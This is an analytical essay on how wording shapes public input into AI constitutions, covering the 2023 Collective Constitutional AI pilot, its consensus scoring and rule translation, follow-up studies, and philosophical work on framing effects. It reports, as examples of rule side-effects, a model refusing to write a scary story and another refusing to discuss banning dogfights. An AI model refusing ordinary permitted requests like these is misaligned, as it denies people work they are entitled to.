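The principles that an AI judge applies can come from the public, as they did in the 2023 pilot by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisers published the votes, the final text and a list of the judgement calls they made, so readers can trace a sentence from the participant who typed it to the instruction the model received. The sentence's wording could have changed the outcome at every step, but the organisers do not report testing how much it did.

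### The question and the examples

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. On a web page, the researchers invited them to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and asked what rules the AI should follow. Participants voted agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements on Polis, an open-source platform for collecting opinions. Anyone who had cast 30 votes could add a statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

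Asking people what rules an AI should follow encourages them to describe good behaviour. They would probably have proposed more prohibitions if they had been asked what an AI must never do.

Participants in pilot runs without examples often misunderstood the task, so the organisers wrote 21 seed statements for the first arrivals to vote on. They labelled 11 as promoting desired behaviour, such as being as helpful as possible, and nine as avoiding undesired behaviour, such as saying racist or sexist things. The remaining one, about respect for non-Western perspectives, had neither label. Of the eight seeds they also labelled potentially controversial, six promote desired behaviour and only one is about avoiding undesired behaviour. Comparing votes on the two kinds of seed would therefore largely mean comparing divisive proposals, such as putting marginalised communities first, with rules that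 hardly anyone disputes, such as not endorsing torture.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements made a material difference, because participants added so many statements of their own and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This is a good argument about the votes, but a weaker one about how participants phrased their own statements, since the seeds were meant to show them what a suitable statement looks like.

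### Moderation

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. It also removed requests that no principle could satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no way to report anything. A statement making a similar point, that the AI should warn users about illegal activity, might have stayed. Where they could, the moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

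Removing duplicate statements saves people from voting on the same idea repeatedly, but it also removes an easy way to test whether wording affects votes. When two participants express the same idea in different words, and different people vote on each version, the result is close to a split ballot, although on Polis an algorithm helps decide who sees which statement.

The organisers selected the most popular statements and then merged similar ones. The list of merged statements includes a few near-duplicates. "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased" are about as equivalent as ordinary sentences get. "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie" are less so, because a chatbot that declines to answer does not lie but does not tell the truth either. Both wordings in each pair had apparently passed the selection, which is mildly reassuring. But the list cannot include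 the pairs that would matter most, in which one wording passed and the other failed, because only statements that passed were eligible for merging.

### A cut-off of 0.723

To choose among the 275 statements, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. For each statement s, the score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

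GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both does. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The table shows invented cases. The overall figures assume groups of 708 and 386 people, the sizes Polis gave before the organisers removed invalid participants.

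| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Included |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.706 | Excluded |
| 95% | 77% | 89% | 0.732 | Included |
| 99% | 72% | 89% | 0.713 | Excluded |

A wording that changed the votes of two people in every hundred could therefore decide whether a statement entered the constitution. The score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found three, a statement with 86% agreement in each would have scored 0.636.

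The organisers set the cutoff for the public's statements at 0.723 to match the number of ideas Anthropic's staff had written into its existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document, then went down the public's ranking until they had 95 there too, because they thought training was more likely to work on a document of similar length.

The cutoff was also close to the median score of 0.70. A statement reaches that score with about 83.7% agreement in each group, so a typical statement missed the cutoff by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rugg found a gap of 21 points between forbidding and not allowing. Even the very small wording effects on the Dutch voting website might move a statement across a cutoff this close.

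Chance might also move a statement across the cut-off. Statements received about 139 votes each on average, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one if each group's votes were spread evenly. With so few votes, a score near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction. Organisers who wanted to test two wordings would need far more votes on each, or they could easily mistake chance for an effect of wording.

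The high bar protects against contradictions. If support is equal in the two groups, a statement and its opposite can both pass only if about 85% of each group agrees with each statement, so at least 70% would have to agree with both. In the earlier example of acquiescence, 60% agreed with each of two opposite statements, so both would score 0.36 and fail. Wording that reverses a majority is a smaller danger in this process than wording that determines which of many popular statements get in.

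Only agreement raises a statement's score. A pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does, so confusing wording can hurt a statement's score just as unpopularity can. A statement that almost everyone rejects is left out. For example, "AI should have emotion" was left out for lack of agreement. If the person who submitted it had written "AI should not have emotion", the same opinions might have produced a principle.

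### Collective good against individual liberty

Two of the seed statements deliberately opposed each other. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached the constitution, because the two groups did not agree on them. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how principles affect models, lists both among the 20 statements participants disagreed with most.

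Low support for both statements is not contradictory, since a person who wants the AI to balance the two aims should reject both. A better sign of acquiescence would be the number of people who agreed with both, which Huang and colleagues do not report. Few people may have voted on both. Someone who votes on 38 of 275 statements has less than a 2% chance of seeing any particular pair, which would be about 19 of the 1,002 participants. The true number is probably higher because these two were seed statements, available from the start. The organisers could have measured how many people agreed with both by showing both to everyone.

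At least nine of the 21 seed statements are on the list of most rejected statements, including support for democracy and the rule against endorsing conspiracy theories. If Kyrychenko and colleagues ranked statements by the number of disagreements rather than the share, the seeds' presence on the list may partly reflect how long they had been collecting votes.

### Merging and translating

After selection, three people independently looked for overlapping statements and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They combined three statements about racism and sexism into one and reduced ten about bias and objectivity to four. Participants had voted only on the original wordings. Merging also changes how much an idea counts in training, because an idea in five principles will guide more comparisons than an idea in one. In their October 2023 account, the organisers concede that keeping the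 duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and say they are unsure they struck the right balance.

The last change of wording was the largest. Constitutional AI needs instructions for picking the better of two answers, so the organisers rewrote nearly every statement to begin "Choose the response that...". They tried to change as little as possible. Little seems lost where "AI should be respectful" became "most respectful", but other statements changed more. The table traces four statements through the rewriting. The origin of the second is inferred, since no other principle in the final text corresponds to it.

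| Statement | Wording in the final principle |
|---|---|
| The AI should never sexually harass users | "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
| The AI should not lie | "as truthful as possible" |
| The AI should not be threatening or aggressive | "least threatening or aggressive" |
| The AI must respect human autonomy | "most respects human autonomy" |

The statement prohibited harassment, while the principle concerns how users see it. The rule against lying seems to have become a request for truthfulness, so the translation may have increased the number of positively worded principles that the organisers later counted.

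A prohibition and a comparison are also different kinds of rule. "The AI should not be threatening" separates answers that break the rule from those that comply, but doesn't rank the compliant ones. "Choose the response that is least threatening" ranks every pair. If both answers are threatening, it favours the milder one, even though the prohibition would reject both. If neither is threatening, it still favours the slightly gentler one, and over many comparisons this can make a model much gentler than the voters intended.

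Huang and colleagues published an exchange that may show this. The public constitution includes a principle preferring the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who wanted a chatbot that isn't frightening may not have objected to it writing scary stories.

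The organisers had considered a template that asked for the response most consistent with a participant's statement, quoted verbatim. This would still have produced comparisons, but in words people had voted on. They rejected it because it departed from a style they knew to work.

### Does the public prefer "do" to "don't"?

In a policy memo from December 2023, the organisers reported that the public's principles tend to promote good behaviour rather than avoid bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both constitutions, so readers can check this. Judging each principle by its main clause, about 45 of the 75 public principles promote something good and 30 discourage something bad, while about 33 of Anthropic's 58 discourage something bad. The difference is real but moderate, and counts will vary a little because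 several principles do both.

It may reflect values, perhaps because ordinary people care more about what a chatbot does for them, while a company's staff worry about what could go wrong. But people may also find it easier to agree with positive wording, as some of the research on question wording would suggest, and the process itself favored such wording. The question asked for rules to follow, slightly more of the labelled seeds were positive than negative, and the scoring discarded any prohibition that people expressed by rejecting its opposite.

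Of the 20 most popular statements that Kyrychenko and colleagues list, ten are requests and ten are prohibitions. This is evidence against easy agreement as the main cause, because if positive wording gave statements a large advantage, requests should outnumber prohibitions at the top of the ranking. However, the prohibitions there, such as those on bullying and on harming users, may be so uncontroversial that no wording could reduce their support.

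Another public process produced widely supported prohibitions. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports overall support of 75% to 81% for three policies on AI. One clause bars a chatbot from suggesting that a user may be dying, except when urging them to call emergency services, and another bars it from producing fake news or evidence about conflicts. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. These policies covered narrower and more dangerous situations than the general question about a chatbot's rules, and people may want prohibitions there. The support figures are for one final text of each policy, so they do not show how much support a positively worded version would have received.

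A split ballot would properly test the effect of wording, with half the participants randomly assigned to each form of the same rule. A first test could compare "The AI should protect users' privacy" with "The AI should not invade users' privacy", although protecting privacy can require more than not invading it.

### What positive wording does to a model

A model might respond differently to the two forms even if voters treated them alike. Kyrychenko and colleagues collected 185 principles, including all 58 of Anthropic's, 40 statements from the public process and items from psychological questionnaires about values. They had Llama-3-8B, a small language model, apply every principle to 1,800 conversations, each with two answers, one of which people had already preferred. Across 333,000 choices, the model picked the preferred answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

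Positively worded principles matched people's preferences more often than negatively worded ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as 27% more likely to match, which overstates the effect because the 27% is an increase in odds, not probability. If negative principles matched 55% of the time, positive ones would match about 61%.

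They illustrate the result with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but their 185 principles are not made up of such pairs, so the comparison is mostly between principles about different things. Rules against giving medical or financial advice were among the lowest scorers, both at 51.3%. Few conversations are about investments, so the financial rule often gives a model little basis for a judgment, while general requests to be helpful or kind apply almost everywhere. That difference in content could explain much of the advantage of positive wording.

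The result changed when they trained one version of Llama on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them. They then had a separate copy of Llama-3-8B compare the new answers with those of the original model. The trained versions won more than 55% of comparisons on several prohibitions, such as the one against being threatening or aggressive, but fewer than 35% on some positive principles, including the one about giving a friendly answer.

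Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals, but not all their results fit this. The lowest score, 23.3% for the model with 58 principles, was on a principle they classed as negative, which asks for moral awareness without condescension. They also trained both models on conversations chosen to provoke harmful answers. This can teach a model to refuse, which satisfies most prohibitions but looks unfriendly. To separate the effect of wording from that of content, someone would have to train two models on the same principles, phrased positively for one and negatively for the other.

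Huang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training two models in the same way except for their constitutions. The models scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also gave clearer positions on harmful subjects. When the models were asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, its answer was yes, while the other model's was a refusal to discuss the subject. Huang and colleagues connect such differences to the positive tone of the public's principles. Those principles also differ in substance, with more about objectivity and disability, so the experiment does not show how much the tone contributed. The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

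### Public input since 2023

The Anthropic pilot was one of five alignment assemblies on the Collective Intelligence Project's roadmap for 2023. The others included one with Taiwan's digital ministry and one with Creative Commons, the licensing organisation, on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. Each had its own core question, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of wording.

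The organisation has since worked on tools that let communities write their own guidelines for AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* gives an example in which participants put legal counsel ahead of parole officers, and suggests that a panel of outside experts would have been unlikely to identify this need. This is evidence that non-experts contribute useful ideas, but it doesn't show how the same people would have voted on a reworded guideline.

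OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and the rules it proposed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's summary of the survey doesn't mention any test of equivalent wordings.

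OpenAI's later ratings, on a scale from "avoid this" to "do this", would suit such a test well. Half the participants could rate "gives its own opinion" and the other half "keeps its opinion to itself". If wording made no difference, an average of 6 for one wording should correspond to an average of about −6 for the other. The criteria that participants wrote can't be tested this way, because only the person who wrote each one rated it.

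Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) has moved away from lists of separate principles and mostly explains how the company wants its model to behave and why, with firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. It is not known to contain any text the public voted on. A split ballot would be harder to run on several pages of reasoning than on a sentence beginning "The AI should", though it could still be used to test the firm rules. Anthropic also surveys Americans about AI, and in 2026 respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Such answers could help a developer decide which subjects its rules should cover, but someone would still have to write the rules.

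Research on how to judge constitutions has so far focused mainly on the finished text. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes criteria that include clarity, generality, coherence (whether the principles contradict one another) and faithfulness (whether people or machines could twist a principle for malicious ends). A principle could meet all of these criteria and still have been adopted because of how it was worded before the vote.

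Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of AI governance. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The campaign's home page does not mention question wording, but the toolkit would be a convenient place for two versions of each core question, since many assemblies would then use both.

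### Agents that speak for people

Google DeepMind is testing a process for public input in which people don't have to attend the discussion themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that each interview one person about a policy and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the policy as the agents talk.

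The first experiment used simulated people and had agents write rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 separate discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, because the agents had already agreed and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. When the agents had to divide a budget among four priorities instead, outcomes varied more and some participants stood to lose. Language models playing people may accept a text more readily than real people would. Still, the contrast suggests that so many statements did well in 2023 partly because a voter can agree that an AI should be fair, helpful, creative and cautious without giving anything up.

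Anthis and colleagues then ran 5,947 budget discussions to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how similar the final budget was to the one wanted by the person the agent represented. The similarity score is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets' percentage shares. If the person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on certain models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no difference.

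Two people with identical preferences could therefore have unequal influence because they instructed their agents differently. In a further study with 746 real participants, people rated the agents above a single AI system that collected their views and wrote the policy, but most would rather have taken part in the discussion themselves.

The budget experiment randomly varied length, cooperativeness, analytical style, use of numbers, speaking order and the underlying model. It did not vary the descriptions of the priorities, such as "limits on government surveillance", though doing so would have added little work because all the discussions were automated.

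## What a reversal shows about a person's values

If someone varied those descriptions and the agreed budgets changed, the organisers would still have to work out what the change showed about the people represented. The company in the dosage poll has the same problem. Its respondents may have taken the two questions to mean different things, or one question may have distorted a preference they really held. They may have had no preference until somebody asked, or good reasons for both answers. Each explanation has serious defenders, and the company's next step depends on which is right.

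### What the choice of words gives away

Because logically equivalent wordings can still suggest different things, Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, reject logical equivalence as the standard for calling two answers inconsistent. In their view, two wordings should lead to the same choice only if a listener could learn nothing relevant from the speaker's decision to use one rather than the other. The argument is a short application of Bayes' theorem. Let C be some fact that matters to the choice, such as the speaker's own liking for an option, and suppose the speaker must use either wording A or wording B. If speakers use A more often when C is true than when it is false, then

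P(C | speaker uses A) > P(C | speaker uses B).

To see whether speakers behave this way, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black sides and one white side. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever happens more often than they expected.

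Listeners seem to know this. In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one, then were asked to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked square. They chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for "a half-empty cup", without realising that the researchers were testing how they understood the phrase. Similarly, a doctor who quotes a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate may suggest that the death rate is unusually high, which gives a patient who doesn't know the usual rate a reason to hesitate.

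Sher and McKenzie say there is too little evidence to know whether this explains the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, they gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, as did 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are evenly divided between the programmes, a committee member who hears about lives saved should put the chance that the speaker favours the sure programme at 63%, and one who hears about deaths should put it at 27%. In *Framing provides reasons*, the philosopher Levy (2022) regards a frame as implicit testimony, which a rational person would take into account.

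Another proposal, from Mandel (2015) in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, is that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the first programme saves between 200 and 600 people and the second saves between none and 200, so it makes sense to choose the first over a gamble but the gamble over the second. Mandel gave people a similar problem about a war zone, then asked how they had understood the number. Of these people, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The wording affected choices only among people who had read the number as "at least". When the text also stated what would happen to everyone else, the share saying "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

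Because Mandel asked about the number after people had chosen, some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice. Adding "exactly" to the problem is a better test, but the results conflict. In Mandel's experiment, the gap between the two wordings fell from 32 percentage points to 16. With about 38 people in each group, chance could explain the fall. Joe and Leif repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite "exactly". One of their colleagues, who runs a version with "exactly" in class every year, had found that 63% chose the sure option under one wording and 25% under the other.

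The best evidence on incomplete descriptions comes from *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), an experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the gamble when the text described it completely and only the description of the sure option varied. The examples are for a version with 600 lives at risk.

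| Sure option, gain wording / loss wording | Chose gamble, gain wording | Chose gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people are saved" / "400 people die" | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both outcomes stated | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "400 people are not saved" / "200 people do not die" | 35.2% | 25.5% |

Completing the description reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 9.9. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison, while DeKay had 477. In the last row the effect is reversed, so the result depends heavily on which half of the outcome the text mentions. Missing information could therefore account for over half of the usual effect. But the results would fit about equally well if people preferred options whose descriptions sound more positive. Neither the missing half nor the "at least" reading can explain the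 9.9-point gap that remains when the description is complete.

A sensible inference from a poll's wording can still mislead whoever commissioned the poll. The dosage poll randomly assigned each respondent the word "forbid" or "allow", so neither word indicated what the company thought. A respondent could reasonably take "forbid" as a sign that the company was worried about the advice, but the answer would then depend partly on a guess about the company's opinion, and the company would be wrong to count it as an independent view.

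### A true preference beneath the mistakes

Many economists treat a reversal as a mistake. They reason that a change of wording that doesn't affect a person's goals gives them no reason to change their answer. Someone who changes it anyway must have made an error at least once, and the preference that counts is the one they would have shown without the error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls the attempt to recover that preference "preference purification", following the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

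The best-known version comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for steering people towards the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Some economists have proposed correcting preferences statistically. In one of their examples, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor would use those answers to estimate how strongly the patient overreacts to losses and misjudges probabilities, correct for both tendencies, and choose according to the preferences that remain.

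Some reversals are clearly mistakes. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired decisions, nobody who saw the totals chose the worse combination. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a similar mistake when they buy identical electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff. The error is obvious in both cases because more money is better than less, however the options are described.

Most questions about values have no such yardstick. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Everyone would leave with either the mug or the money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. Defending both figures at once is hard, and the experiment doesn't show which one is distorted.

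The economists' main objection is that a person may have no underlying preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who chooses whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes but perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is better for him, he can choose the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

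Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" whose choices are distorted by psychological faults. Psychologists have studied the faults, but nobody has explained how the agent would arrive at a consistent ranking of everything. There is no reason to expect the slow, reflective system in theories of fast and slow thinking, which some economists may identify with this agent, to produce complete preferences on its own. That system probably evolved later than the fast one, to help it with difficult problems.

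Hausman replied that purified preferences require no such agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, we can say she would prefer fruit if she were rational, whatever mechanism produced her attitudes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledging that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

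The example of the woman is convincing because her other attitudes all support the same conclusion. Some respondents to the dosage poll may be like her. Someone who firmly believes that only doctors should recommend doses, but carelessly said no to "forbid", has made an error. A pollster could identify it with a follow-up question, but not from the two poll results alone. A respondent with no such belief may not have made an error.

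### Values that the question helps to build

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the opposite suspicion in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He contrasted two assumptions researchers make. One is that people have ready answers to most questions, which any clear question will bring out. The other is that people have only a few basic values and have to work out what these imply whenever they meet something new.

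If the second assumption is right, people can reverse a preference without making an error. Few people have considered whether a chatbot should recommend a dose without a doctor's approval. Most have to construct a preference, in Slovic's sense, by weighing safety against access to help, and if the wording changes the result, neither answer is truer. The strongest evidence is Ariely and colleagues' experiment with the unpleasant noise, since hardly any participants can have arrived already knowing what payment they would want for hearing it.

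Answering can also change what a person wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They conclude that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. They also distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants to relatively persistent abstract values such as security and benevolence. This fits Fischhoff's second assumption. A person might value security all their life and still have no settled view on chatbots and medicine.

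In 1993, economists were using surveys to put a price on environmental damage. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that year that someone who elicits values should work as an architect, helping people build a defensible statement of what they value, rather than as an archaeologist uncovering one that already exists. The architect would break the problem into separate objectives, ask how much of one objective a person would give up for another, and point out conflicts for the person to resolve.

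This approach accepts the elicitor's influence, which raises the question of who the architect should be. Two competent architects could lead the same person to different, defensible conclusions. If one works for an AI developer, the developer has helped to shape the public opinion that it then promises to follow. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's values only in ways that people endorse on reflection, but someone has to word the question of whether they endorse the influence, and that wording could also affect their answer.

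People seem to construct their answers partly from something lasting that was there before the question. The students whose prices followed their social security numbers still agreed on which products were better, and the raters in PluriHarms differed from one another in ways that persisted from prompt to prompt.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In Greek legend, King Agamemnon cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez uses the story to argue that a person can have good reasons for both answers. Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act, yet he would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter.

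Bermúdez (2020), in *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone has them when they prefer A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome described in two ways. Bermúdez holds that this can be rational. The argument assumes that some outcomes matter in several ways and that each description draws attention to different considerations. If those considerations are all real reasons, a person who responds to each sees the problem more fully than someone who has thought of it in only one way.

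Similar conflicts could arise in rules for chatbots. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot about harming herself, and the company asks people whether the chatbot should inform her parents. Someone might prefer protecting a child to staying silent, but also prefer staying silent to betraying a confidence. Informing the parents would both protect the child and betray her confidence. A poll that used only one of these descriptions would record a clear preference and miss the conflict.

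Critics accept that people feel torn in this way but deny that their preferences are circular. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, suggest that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon values obedience and hates murder, but he still has to decide what he thinks of an act that is both. According to *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), the argument fails because once Agamemnon realises that the two descriptions refer to one act, he can't treat them as separate things to prefer.

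Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez largely assumes the wordings in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments are not evidence about rationality either way. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez does not go far enough, and that moral reasons may explain reversals even in many standard experiments.

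The critics are probably right about Agamemnon's final choice. He must either kill Iphigenia or not, and he can't decide by a ranking that changes with the description. The same is true of the teenager's chatbot, which must either inform a parent or not. But their objection doesn't make Agamemnon's reasons less real, and a rule-writer who knew about both reasons could do more than count votes. The rule might have the chatbot tell teenagers at the start when it would inform a parent, so that doing so wouldn't betray their confidence.

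Showing people both wordings together should help tell these explanations apart. Someone who slipped or misunderstood should settle on one answer and stick to it, while someone who had no preference should be easy to persuade either way. Someone with good reasons on both sides should remain torn. When Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted students with their own reversals, most changed an answer but two stood by both, so a single explanation may not fit everyone.

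### Do framing effects discredit moral beliefs?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong goes further, arguing that if wording often changes people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable and nobody should trust one without independent support. He reasons that a change of words cannot make a right act wrong, so when people judge the same act differently under two descriptions, one of their judgments must be false.

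The philosopher Joshua May replied that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. Joanna Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes supports this view. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, dispute May's estimates. They add that framing effects would be a problem for moral judgments even if those estimates were correct.

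If 20% of people switch their judgment when the wording changes, each of them is wrong under one of the two wordings, so wording alone makes an average of one judgment in ten false. A source that is right nine times out of ten would be useful if people could tell which judgments to doubt, but they seem bad at this. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices. In the Swedish park, people with strong moral convictions were no better than others at noticing that a statement had been reversed. This gives the 2019 reply some support, whichever estimate is right.

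The weaker step is the claim that one of the two judgments must be false. A person who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has judged a different programme under each wording, and may have judged both correctly. The disease problem also asks people to choose a programme, not to say which one is wrong. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and someone who considers both acceptable can choose the sure one today and the gamble tomorrow without holding a false moral belief.

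Most of the published experiments on moral framing use some version of that problem. They give good grounds for distrusting a snap judgment between two closely matched options, but almost none for doubting that a chatbot should refuse to help a torturer, which few people would deny under any wording. In any case, Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that intuitions need independent support, which means checking them. One obvious check is to read the other wording before relying on the answer.

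### Evidence about values and the right to be heard

An answer that depends on wording can still be informative. In the dosage poll, 42% would allow the advice and 44% would forbid it. If respondents with weak views said no to both questions, as research on the two verbs suggests, about 14% would neither allow nor forbid it. The company has learned that opinion is divided and that either rule would disappoint a large minority, though it can't claim that most people are firmly on one side.

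People have a right to be heard even if their answers reveal little about their values. Countries let people vote in referendums because the result will bind them, without testing whether they would vote the same way on a reworded question. Likewise, people who have to live with a chatbot's rules have a claim to influence them even if their views are unsettled. This claim obliges the developer to ask a fair question, show people how it interpreted their answers and let them correct that interpretation, but not to carry out whatever they answered first.

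The difference matters when developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Doing so may well improve the measurement, but inconsistency is not spread evenly. On the Dutch voting website, opposite words had the largest effect on users with little education and political interest. Filtering for consistency could therefore exclude more of the people who are already hardest to reach through public processes. The filter would do the least harm if developers used it to decide whom to ask again.

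Preference purification carries a similar risk, since it replaces what people said with what an expert thinks they would have said. There may be no alternative when a patient is unconscious, but members of the public can usually speak for themselves, so an organiser who suspects a mistake can ask them about it.

When one wording produces a majority for a rule and an equally fair wording produces a majority against it, the result depends on which wording the organisers chose. Organisers therefore also have a responsibility not to call the result the will of the public, because that would give their own choice undue authority.

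### Collecting reasons instead of verdicts

People's reasons may be more stable than their verdicts, which can change with the wording. Two recent proposals would base AI rules on reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that participants in the Anthropic pilot voted on a mixture of policies, goals and vague hopes, such as "The AI should be fun". Two people who agree with that statement may want different things.

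They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about.

Their process starts with a message that a user might send to a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what a good reply should take into account, and the interview produces a "values card" describing those criteria. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another that people consider wiser in a particular context.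 Developers could train a model to follow the values that rank highest.

Replacing slogans with criteria can remove some conflicts. The slogans "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" conflict, but a single reply could meet two of the participants' criteria: helping the girl find steps that affirm her autonomy and helping her find people with more life experience. The graph also ties each value to its context, which fits Bermúdez's view that different aspects of a situation provide different reasons.

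In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

These are good signs of acceptance, but they don't show that the cards describe values people held beforehand. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic would expect a successful architect to give people a clearer idea of what matters, and here the architect is a language model that asks the questions and helps put the answers into words. Approving a card is weak evidence that it is accurate, since many of the people Hall and colleagues tested accepted reversed versions of their own answers. The comparison between cards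 is also a survey question, and the word "wiser" in it may favour the value that sounds more mature. People might choose differently if asked which value they would want the chatbot to follow.

Randomly assigning participants to two interviewers with different styles would show how much the interviewer influences the results. If the same values ranked highest in both groups, the graph would be much more convincing.

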